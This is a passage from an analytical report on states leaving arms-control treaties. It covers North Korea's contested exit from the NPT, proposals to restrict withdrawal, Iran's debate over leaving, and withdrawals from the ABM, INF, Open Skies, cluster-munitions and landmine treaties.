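The NPT's three depositaries, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, responded to North Korea's announcement within three weeks. They questioned whether its stated reasons were extraordinary events relating to the treaty's subject, and urged it to retract the announcement (*Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*, Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar, 1993).

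On 11 June, the day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, American and North Korean negotiators issued a joint statement, which the Peace Agreements Database lists as *Joint Statement of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1993). In it, North Korea agreed to suspend its withdrawal but did not revoke the notice. The choice of the word "suspend" caused much of the later legal trouble.

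### Nine years of "unique status"

North Korea soon claimed that the suspension had put it in a special legal position. In a memorandum attached to Pak (1994), *Letter dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, its foreign ministry argued that the safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993. The ministry said the country owed the IAEA only enough access to show that it had diverted no material since the last full inspections. North Korea therefore let inspectors service their cameras and check seals. But in March 1994 it stopped them from taking certain samples at its reprocessing plant, where it could extract plutonium from used fuel. It objected that those samples would have helped the agency check the original inventory.

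The memorandum quotes an American official saying that Washington understood this "unique status". The quotation comes only from North Korea, and the IAEA's governing bodies rejected the claim. But the United States had agreed to a statement that used the word "suspend", which gave North Korea some basis for its claim.

That spring, North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor without inspectors present, and the United States considered a military strike. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 and helped defuse the crisis. In October, the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA supervision, remain a party to the NPT and eventually comply fully with safeguards. In return, it would get two power reactors less suited to making weapons material, and fuel oil until they were ready.

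The freeze held for eight years. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* credits it with stopping plutonium production throughout, though the IAEA could never verify the original inventory. The deal broke down in October 2002, when American diplomats told North Korea they had evidence that it was working on uranium enrichment. The United States and its partners suspended the oil shipments. In December North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen plants, then cut the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors.

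### The announcement of January 2003

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the NPT, effective the next day. It claimed to need no further notice because it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993. It also declared that it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons" and that its nuclear activities "at this stage" would be peaceful, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korea Says It Will Withdraw From Global Nuclear Arms Treaty* (2003). No state had previously left the treaty, which had been in force for 33 years.

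The date mattered because the safeguards agreement would last only while North Korea was a party to the NPT. If the exit was valid on 11 January, the IAEA had lost its legal right to inspect; otherwise, every day without inspectors was a further violation. Carlson (2003) explains in *The crisis in North Korea* that the IAEA's board relied on the three-month rule when it reported North Korea to the Security Council in February.

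### Could the old notice be resumed?

Article X does not require the three months to run without a break, and North Korea's case rests on this. The other governments had been free to object to the withdrawal since 1993, and even Hogg, speaking for a depositary, had told Parliament that North Korea "suspended its intention to withdraw". North Korea's foreign ministry also argued, in a statement reported in Dawn's *N. Korea threatens to pull out of NPT*, that the Agreed Framework had kept the withdrawal on hold until the new reactors were built.

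The arguments against are stronger. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal but has no rule for pausing one. North Korea had also promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party, which is hard to reconcile with a notice that could take effect overnight. Most importantly, the notice period exists to give other governments time to respond. If a state could suspend its notice on the last day and resume it ten years later, any member could give notice once and permanently keep the option of leaving within a day. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, called the claim to a unique status "legally untenable".

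Even so, short notice may not make a withdrawal void. Kirgis reads the three-month notice as a promise by the departing state, not a condition of leaving. On that reading, North Korea could have left at once, but would have owed compensation to any state that could show the missing notice had harmed it. He also considers whether the exit may have taken effect three months later, and is certain of neither answer.

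### Were the reasons good enough?

Bunn and Timerbaev think neither of the 1993 grounds met the standard. The two allies had held many such exercises before, so this one was not extraordinary, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also doubt that bias among inspectors, even if real, relates to the treaty's subject.

The argument that a dispute over inspectors falls outside the NPT's subject matter seems too strict, because the treaty itself requires safeguards. A better objection is that North Korea had agreed to inspections when it joined, so a demand for one could hardly count as an extraordinary threat to its supreme interests. The North Korean memorandum called the Team Spirit exercise "a nuclear war test", which, if true, would make the exercise relevant to the treaty's subject matter.

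In 2003 North Korea had a better argument that its reasons for withdrawing related to the treaty's subject. Its letter to the other parties cited President Bush's description of the country as part of an "axis of evil" and the American policy of pre-emptive strikes, according to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003). An American review of nuclear policy had also named North Korea as a possible target in December 2001, according to IEER's *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. A nuclear threat against a state that has given up nuclear weapons is closely related to the NPT's central bargain, although the United States was reacting in part to North Korea's own weapons work.

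But North Korea could not easily combine these new reasons with its old notice. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that if North Korea was completing its 1993 withdrawal, it had to rely on the reasons it gave then. To rely on the events of 2002, it had to give new notice and wait another three months.

North Korea therefore probably broke the rule on notice. It did state its reasons, as required. The clause lets the departing state decide whether its reasons justify leaving, so even if North Korea's were weak, it is harder to conclude that it had no right to leave.

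### Can a state in breach withdraw?

By 2003 the IAEA's board had repeatedly found North Korea in violation of its safeguards agreement. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström contrasts this with the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The United States left because its planned missile defences would have violated that treaty, whereas North Korea invoked the exit clause after breaking the rules.

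Article X does not make compliance with the treaty a condition of leaving. The drafters could have included such a condition, as the League of Nations Covenant did. In 2004, Germany made one of several later proposals to tighten the clause, suggesting the parties agree that a state violating the NPT cannot use its right to withdraw. Its call for a new agreement suggests that the existing text did not clearly contain such a rule.

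After a state withdraws, the other parties still have a legal claim over its past violations, but that claim does not keep inspectors in the country or make later bomb-building a breach of the NPT.

### January, April or never?

| Date of exit | Who has taken this view | Main argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2003 | North Korea | It had one day of its 1993 notice left | Article X has no provision for pausing a notice |
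| 10 April 2003 | Most observers at the time, according to du Preez and Potter | The January announcement began a new three-month period | North Korea denied that it was giving a new notice |
| Never | The G8 governments, by implication, in 2005 | North Korea did not meet the conditions in Article X | Nobody has clear authority to declare an exit invalid |

The April date seems the most reasonable because it gives the other parties the notice they were owed without keeping a state in the treaty forever over a procedural mistake. Bunn and Timerbaev note that by 2005 far more than three months had passed on any count, so the missing days were no longer a reason to think North Korea might still be a member. Anyone who believes it never left has to rely on the weakness of its reasons for withdrawing or on its violations.

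Governments have been inconsistent about whether North Korea had left the treaty. At a summit in February 2003, the NPT parties in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, "noted the withdrawal". North Korea had reportedly persuaded them to drop a call to reverse it. In 2005 the G8, which included all three depositaries, called for North Korea's "full compliance with the NPT", as if it were still a party. Two months later, in talks with five other governments, North Korea promised to abandon its weapons and return to the treaty, which suggests that it had left.

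### How the other parties avoided a ruling

The depositaries responded jointly to the 1993 notice within three weeks. In 2003, according to Kucia's *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats*, they could not agree on North Korea's status before 10 April, so the UN had no guidance when the parties met in Geneva at the end of that month.

The chairman of the NPT Preparatory Committee's second session, László Molnár of Hungary, took North Korea's nameplate into his own custody. Displaying it would have suggested that the withdrawal was still in doubt, and removing it would have accepted that the country had left. *Report of the Preparatory Committee on its second session* (2003) reproduces his statement, which notes "diverging views" on North Korea's status and says he will not open a debate. He had the secretariat keep the nameplate in the conference room throughout the session, and added that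 this did not prejudice the outcome of consultations. The chair of the 2005 review conference also held the nameplate aside.

Seven years after the announcement, UN documents still listed North Korea among the parties but noted that its status was uncertain. The International Peace Institute suggests several reasons for the reluctance to accept the withdrawal. If North Korea came back, the parties could treat the episode as something less than a withdrawal, much as the UN did with Indonesia in 1966. If they accepted the exit, they would have to do nothing, which might encourage others to leave, or punish a state for using a right the treaty gives it. They would also be acknowledging a new kind of nuclear power, one that had prepared its weapons programme as a member and then left.

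During the NPT review conference in May 2026, North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, complained that the United States and others were questioning his country's status under the treaty. He said it would not be bound by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever", according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). By then North Korea had tested six nuclear devices and, by AFP's account, probably possessed dozens of warheads.

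### What the Security Council did

In 1993, most of the Security Council seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the NPT and make no nuclear weapons, according to Bunn and Rhinelander. China objected, and the resolution that passed only called on North Korea to allow inspections. North Korea refused, and the Council repeated the call in a March 1994 statement.

The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council again on 12 February 2003, by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. Russia called the referral premature and wanted direct talks between Washington and Pyongyang. A week later the Council met briefly and passed the matter to experts. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) records what followed. American officials reported in late February that North Korea had restarted its reactor. On 8 April China and Russia blocked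 a public statement criticising North Korea. The Council met in private on 9 April, the day before the three-month notice period ended, and its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern". The Council made no demand and did not rule on the withdrawal.

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than three and a half years after announcing its withdrawal from the NPT. The UN Security Council responded to the test by adopting Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows binding measures against threats to the peace. The resolution imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal announcement and return to the treaty.

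### What the notice period achieved

Article X gave other governments a warning and a forum in which to respond, and in 1993 they made some use of both. The depositaries challenged North Korea's reasons, the UN Security Council passed a resolution, and the 12 June deadline gave American and North Korean negotiators a reason to reach an understanding. The talks that began then led to the eight-year freeze, although the threat of force and the offer of reactors probably did more to secure it than Article X did.

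In 2003 the same procedure achieved almost nothing. North Korea tried to cut the notice period to one day, but for governments that rejected its argument, the withdrawal would not take effect until 10 April. They could have used that time to insist that North Korea readmit inspectors while the Security Council examined its reasons for leaving. Bunn and Rhinelander blame China for preventing even this. A longer notice period would probably not have helped, because China and Russia objected to the Council being involved at all, and the Iraq war had further divided the Council's members.

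Governments also learned little from the warning. They already knew something was wrong, because North Korea had expelled the inspectors before it announced its withdrawal. A formal notice would be more useful if a state gave it before breaking the rules.

Ahlström, writing the year after North Korea withdrew, found that the requirement to explain its decision had not restrained it and that it had suffered no consequences for leaving. The Security Council's later sanctions only partly change the second finding, because they were a response to the bomb test. North Korea might well have built its weapons even without Article X, as it had already broken its safeguards agreement. But the clause gave it an argument that building them was lawful, and the other parties have never formally answered that argument.

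## Can leaving the NPT be made harder, and might Iran leave?

The NPT's members never settled whether North Korea had left, but several governments began looking for ways to stop another state from doing the same. They worry mainly about a gap in the safeguards. The safeguards agreement of a member without nuclear weapons covers all its nuclear material, but under the standard text, the agreement and the IAEA's general right to inspect end when the state leaves the NPT. The state keeps its enriched uranium, centrifuges and trained engineers, including whatever it obtained from abroad by promising peaceful use.

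Some inspection rights may survive withdrawal. Older safeguards agreements cover particular reactors or shipments and can apply again once the general agreement ends, and some suppliers write their own conditions into contracts. But these agreements and conditions cover only specified items and what the state makes with them, so inspectors would usually have no right to visit a plant the state built on its own.

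### Proposals to close the gap

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that the UN Security Council automatically review any notice of withdrawal. Bunn and Rhinelander wanted the Council to announce in advance that it would examine every notice, judge whether the state was leaving to make weapons, and decide how to prevent it. Governments could then no longer argue, as they did in 2003, over whether to discuss a withdrawal, but any of the five permanent members could still veto action.

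A panel of former ministers and presidents, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, wanted inspectors to immediately check the compliance of any state that gave notice of withdrawal, on the UN Security Council's orders if necessary. Inspectors could then use the three-month notice period to look for hidden work before their rights expired. North Korea offered no inspections during its notice period in 1993, according to Bunn and Timerbaev.

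Other proposals would keep safeguards in place after a state has left. In 2004 Germany suggested that equipment, technology and know-how obtained through NPT membership should stay under IAEA safeguards, and in peaceful use, forever. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium, but they have no comparable way to keep know-how in peaceful use. Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities went further than Germany and proposed continuing safeguards on all the nuclear material and facilities a country has when it leaves, including plants it built itself. They also wanted the UN Security Council to declare in advance that leaving the treaty to make weapons with them would be a threat to peace.

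In 2004, France proposed that the Council could bar a departing state from using nuclear items it had acquired from other countries while a member, and that the state should return them. Bunn and Rhinelander note that it is unclear what North Korea would have had to give up. It had copied its plutonium-producing reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it with uranium from its own mines.

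France also wanted departing states to remain liable for earlier breaches, and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested that the Council say so in a resolution. Such a resolution would mostly restate Article 70 of the Vienna Convention.

### Resolution 1887

The Security Council unanimously adopted parts of these proposals in Resolution 1887, at a summit in September 2009. The Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal, including the reasons the state gave, "without delay", and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.

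The Council also urged countries that export nuclear goods to make buyers agree to keep those goods under safeguards even if the buyer's safeguards agreement ends. It encouraged exporters to reserve the right to take back the goods and any plutonium or enriched uranium made with them. But it did not make these conditions compulsory or order safeguards to continue on everything else a departing state owns. No state has given notice since 2009, so nobody knows how the Council would keep its promise.

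### The objection that this rewrites the treaty

The Non-Aligned Movement, whose roughly 120 members include Egypt, Indonesia and Iran, defends withdrawal as a sovereign right and opposes reinterpreting Article X to restrict it. On this view, reformers are trying to amend the treaty without following its amendment procedure. Brazil raised a similar concern in 1968, and the United States also called withdrawal a sovereign right in 2005. Egypt took a stricter line while the treaty was being negotiated. Bunn and Timerbaev quote its delegation as saying that withdrawal should "not be a matter of absolute discretionary power" but should depend on a violation of the treaty, or on some country supplying nuclear weapons to another.

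Formally amending the NPT to make leaving harder would be very difficult. A majority of the parties must ratify an amendment, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's board when the amendment is circulated. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it, so a government that wanted to keep an easy exit could decline to ratify.

Supporters of reform can reply that most of their proposals leave the right to withdraw intact. An exporter can attach conditions to what it sells, and the Council's power to act against a threat to peace comes from the UN Charter. The objection is much stronger against Germany's other proposal, to deny withdrawal to a state that is violating the treaty, because the drafters of Article X included no such condition. The parties could adopt the condition as an agreed interpretation, but only if the governments that object consented.

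States without nuclear weapons also have a political reason to resist stricter exit terms. The terms would fall mainly on them, while they complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promise to disarm. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in May 2026 that nuclear powers were wrong to expect others to keep their side of the bargain even if they did not keep their own (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026).

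### What the review conferences did

The parties review the treaty about every five years and normally decide by consensus. The 2005 conference ended without agreement on any of these proposals. The 2010 conference's final document recorded that "numerous states" favoured consultations after a notice of withdrawal and accepted that suppliers could require the return of equipment. It also recorded disagreement about how to interpret the right to leave. These passages were in a part that the conference noted but did not adopt as an agreed position.

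The next three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, all failed. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three had never failed in a row before. The Vienna Group of Ten (2024) still listed "discouraging withdrawal" among the topics of *Addressing "Vienna issues"*, its working paper for the 2026 conference. Despite the group's name, eleven countries submitted the paper, including Australia, Canada and Sweden.

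But withdrawal had little or no part in the review conference's failure in May 2026. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his last draft to a decision because he could see there was no consensus. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that an important reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

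The UN's summary of how the drafts changed lists sections on disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and the review process, but does not mention any provision on withdrawal. The drafters removed a paragraph on North Korea, apparently because Russia objected. Yet the other parties still do not accept North Korea's exit as valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

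### Iran's debate on leaving

Iran has been a member of the NPT since 1970. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, which were under IAEA safeguards. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. It later let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power reactor but kept them out of the bombed ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

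The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. A month later, a member of parliament, Malek Shariati, announced a fast-track bill to leave the NPT and repeal the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) noted that parliament had not met since the strikes began.

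On 18 June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, but the 60 days allowed for a final agreement ran out in August. On 9 September, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations. Russia, China and Niger voted against. A referral in 2006 led to binding demands and sanctions. This time Russia and China joined Iran in denying that the referral had a legal basis, so the Council is unlikely to act.

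Another fast-track withdrawal bill followed that month. Its advocate, Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, said membership brought Iran "nothing but losses". The bill needed the Speaker's approval before it could be debated, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. By 29 September the deputy speaker was saying parliament would consider leaving, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026).

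On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who appoint and oversee the Supreme Leader, said it was an unavoidable necessity to examine withdrawal and revise the country's defence doctrine. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026) gives this more weight than the bills, because until then the idea had circulated mainly in parliament. However, the clerics only asked officials to study leaving, and to follow the Leader's guidance. The new Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, would have the final say over any decision by the National Security Council, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).

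He does not appear to have decided. On 23 November the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that nobody had told the ministry of a decision to leave and that Iran remained a party, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. The same day Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's security committee, said that members would pass a withdrawal bill quickly once the state had decided. His remarks, reported in TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, suggest that parliament is waiting for an order from above.

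At the start of December 2026, there was still no report that Iran had given notice, so the three-month notice period had not begun. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, had just added a condition, saying the IAEA could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks.

### Would Iran's reasons meet Article X?

Iran has a better case for withdrawing than North Korea had. A nuclear-armed party to the treaty and a nuclear-armed country outside it bombed sites under the treaty's safeguards, and the second war killed Iran's leader. It is hard to deny that these events are extraordinary or that they relate to the treaty's subject. Shariati quoted Article X in support of his bill. Another member of parliament, Ebrahim Rezaei, said the treaty had not protected Iran from attack by nuclear powers, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*.

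One reply is that the NPT never guaranteed such protection, since the rules on the use of force are in the UN Charter. This would matter under Egypt's old test, which required a violation of the treaty itself, but the clause as adopted does not require one.

Critics also point to Iran's own conduct. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel's first strikes, and again in June 2026. *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), a Jewish Press editorial hostile to Iran, argues that the attacks were a response to Iran's stockpile of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and its refusal to account for it. If so, Iran helped create the danger it would cite, which makes its reasons less persuasive but, as with North Korea, does not clearly take away its right to leave.

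Iran's government says it doesn't want nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say what it would gain by leaving. The treaty's main burdens on Iran are the ban on such weapons and the inspections. If Iran accepts the ban, its case for leaving depends on the inspections. Its mission in Vienna claims that inspectors' information could help an enemy choose targets, but Iran has already kept inspectors out of the bombed sites without leaving the treaty.

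Withdrawal also would not end the Security Council's demands that Iran stop enriching uranium, because they do not depend on NPT membership. The Council first made these demands in 2006 and suspended them under the 2015 deal. They returned in 2025, although Iran, Russia and China dispute this.

The proposed return of foreign equipment would do little to limit an Iranian weapons programme. It could cover the Bushehr reactor, which Russia supplied, but Iran makes its own centrifuges, having obtained the early designs from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Continued safeguards on everything in the country would cover the centrifuges too, if Iran let inspectors in.

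### Does the threat to leave work?

Iranian officials openly tie the decision to leave to what other countries do. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the decision would depend on US behaviour. According to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026), he also listed Iran's terms for ending the war, including the release of frozen assets and an end to the naval blockade. Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026) reports that he warned that Iran might leave if military action against it resumed.

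Iran has gained little visible benefit from threatening to leave the NPT. Bunn and Rhinelander noted in 2005 that Iranian negotiators had sometimes hinted at leaving if pressed too hard. Since then the IAEA's board has referred Iran to the Security Council twice, the Council has imposed sanctions, and the United States and Israel have bombed the country in two wars. Other governments may have held back in ways nobody can observe. The board's September resolution expressed support for diplomacy, but there is no evidence that fear of withdrawal was the reason.

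Iran's threat to leave is weak partly because Iran already withholds much of what other governments would lose if it left. The IAEA has had no access to the key sites since June 2025 and cannot establish what happened to the enriched uranium. If Iran left, other governments would still lose inspections at the undamaged sites, their legal claim to inspect the rest, and Iran's promise not to build a bomb.

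Iran could also lose support in the Security Council if it left. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, has called the NPT a cornerstone of non-proliferation and said Russia has no interest in Iran leaving, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Багаи*. Baghaei says Iran consults Moscow and Beijing but decides for itself.

A formal notice would put more pressure on other governments than another bill would. It might lead to talks, as North Korea's did in 1993, and Iran could revoke it if the talks succeeded. But the notice would give the two countries that have bombed Iran three months' warning of when its promise not to build nuclear weapons would end.

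## What happened when states left other arms treaties?

If Iran gave notice, it would be at most the second state to leave the NPT. States have left several other arms treaties since 2001, all under clauses that require six months' notice.

| Treaty | State leaving | Notice | Exit took effect | The treaty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | United States | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Ended |
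| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | United States | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Ended |
| Open Skies Treaty | United States | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Continued |
| Open Skies Treaty | Russia | 18 June 2021 | 18 December 2021 | Continued |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Lithuania | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | Continued |
| Mine Ban Convention | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Continued |
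| Mine Ban Convention | Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Continued |
| Mine Ban Convention | Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Continued |

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. The idea was that neither side would need extra missiles if the other could not defend itself against them. By 2001 the United States wanted a nationwide defence, which the treaty forbade.

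The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a supreme-interests clause, so the United States had to name extraordinary events in its withdrawal notice. It cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles to other states and to armed groups, and did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. No outside body could rule on whether these events threatened America's supreme interests. Russia could have argued that missiles other countries might one day build did not yet do so, but President Putin did not press the point. He called the decision a mistake and said it did not endanger Russia.

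The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. But START II had never taken effect, and three weeks earlier the two presidents had signed a new treaty to reduce their deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. The United States installed its first new interceptors in Alaska in 2004. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal, though research on at least one of them, a manoeuvring glide vehicle, dated back to the 1980s.

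### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was less than 500 kilometres, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. Russia put the 9M729 on display in January 2019, but the display could not establish the missile's range.

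When the United States gave notice the following month, it named the Russian violation as the extraordinary event. It also treated the violation as a material breach and immediately suspended its obligations, and Russia suspended its obligations in response. The six-month notice period therefore did little to restrain either side. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. Its NATO allies supported the withdrawal and blamed Russia.

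Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had not done so. NATO did not take the offer seriously, because it believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for medium-range missiles to the Philippines for an exercise, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia. The promise was a political pledge with no exit clause, so Russia could drop it without notice.

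### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory and share the photographs. It had 34 parties in 2020. A state can leave without claiming that its supreme interests are at stake, but within 60 days of its notice the other parties must hold a conference to consider the effects of its withdrawal.

The United States complained that Russia restricted flights near the Georgian border and over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania. France, Germany and other European governments shared these complaints but regretted the American decision to withdraw. The parties' conference, held by video in July 2020, did not change the outcome.

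After the US withdrawal, Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still photograph Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington. Russia asked the remaining members for written guarantees that they would not, did not get the ones it wanted, and left a year after the United States. The treaty continued with 32 parties, but they could no longer use it to fly over the United States or Russia, the two largest military powers it had covered.

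### Lithuania and cluster munitions

In 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave a treaty that bans a whole class of weapons for every member. It left the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which prohibits weapons that scatter small bombs over a wide area. Many of these bombs fail to explode on impact and can kill people years later.

Lithuania had never made, stockpiled or used cluster munitions. In its withdrawal notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), it said it had signed early in the hope that the rest of its region would follow. But Russia had stayed out, invaded Ukraine and used the weapons widely there. Lithuania also argued that newer types with self-destruct features were less dangerous to civilians.

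Like the landmine ban, the Convention on Cluster Munitions does not let a state leave during a war. In *The Government approves denunciation of the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024), Lithuania's defence ministry warned that a country that waited until a war started to withdraw would have "no legal right nor time" to obtain the weapons and prepare to use them.

The other members expressed regret but did not dispute Lithuania's right to leave. Carlos Sorreta, the Philippine ambassador who held the treaty's presidency, called withdrawal a "sovereign prerogative" in *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania's effective withdrawal* (Sorreta, 2025), and hoped that no other state would follow. The treaty had 112 parties in September 2026, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed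 use of cluster munitions by a party since governments adopted the convention in 2008.

### Five exits from the landmine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Convention, also called the Ottawa Convention, prohibits mines that explode when a person steps on or touches them. On 18 March 2025, twelve days after Lithuania's first exit took effect, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland said their countries should leave this treaty too. Two weeks later, Finland also decided to leave, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*.

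Each departing state had to send a full explanation to the other parties, the depositary and the UN Security Council. Estonia described its exit in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025) as a limited response to the Russian threat, and argued that mines, combined with other weapons, could slow an invading army. Latvia had destroyed its last stockpiled mines in 2010 but now considered such weapons irreplaceable, according to the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025). Finland gave only three sentences of explanation, reproduced in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), saying that it wanted to be ready for a long, large-scale war.

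Poland's government makes the most general argument in its notice. In the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), it says that an enemy could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". This asymmetry already existed when Poland joined in 2012, since Russia has never been a party and the treaty forbids mines whatever a member's enemies do. But by 2025 the risk of an invasion had risen, which made the disadvantage seem much more serious.

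Opponents of the withdrawals doubt that mines are useful enough to justify the harm they do. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that civilians made up 90 per cent of recorded casualties in 2024, and almost half of those civilians were children. That figure includes casualties from other explosive remnants of war and comes mostly from places with poor records of marking and clearing minefields. The departing governments promised to protect civilians better, but they have not yet had to keep that promise in a war.

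At least 22 member states, the Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General voiced concern about the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). When the parties met in Geneva that December, some delegates acknowledged the departing countries' security fears. In their final report, the parties expressed "regret" and called the exits a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, objected that this was too weak (Abramson, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026).

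The exits soon affected weapons production. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, starting in 2026, and its officials have talked of exporting some to allies. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. The figures are from the campaigners' yearly survey, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, as reported in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

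The same survey counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, ten per cent more than in 2024. The main causes of the increase were new mines in Myanmar and the return of refugees to contaminated land in Syria. Neither country belongs to the treaty. The five withdrawals cannot explain the increase, because the first took effect only on 27 December.

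The survey, published in late November 2026, lists no withdrawals after the first five. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the convention in 2025 and Lebanon joined later, so it had 162 parties by then, four fewer than just before the exits.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine also wanted to leave the landmine ban, but it was already at war, so any withdrawal it gave notice of would not take effect until the fighting ended. President Zelensky nevertheless signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025. The foreign ministry said that the convention limited Ukraine's ability to defend itself against a country that was not bound by it (Petrenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention*).

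Ukraine then tried suspension instead. With 299 votes, parliament approved a suspension that would last until Russia's aggression had completely stopped, as Bereziuk reports in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*. On 18 July the government informed the UN that it had suspended the treaty's operation from the previous day. The one-sentence message, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), cites the Vienna Convention without naming an article.

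According to Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention*, Ukraine relied on the rule about a fundamental change of circumstances, which can justify suspension as well as withdrawal. This argument has two serious weaknesses. First, the change must be one that the parties did not foresee, but they wrote a rule for states at war into the exit clause. Second, they agreed never to use mines "under any circumstances". Ukraine also skipped the Vienna Convention's three-month wait for objections, without giving reasons or claiming special urgency in its message.

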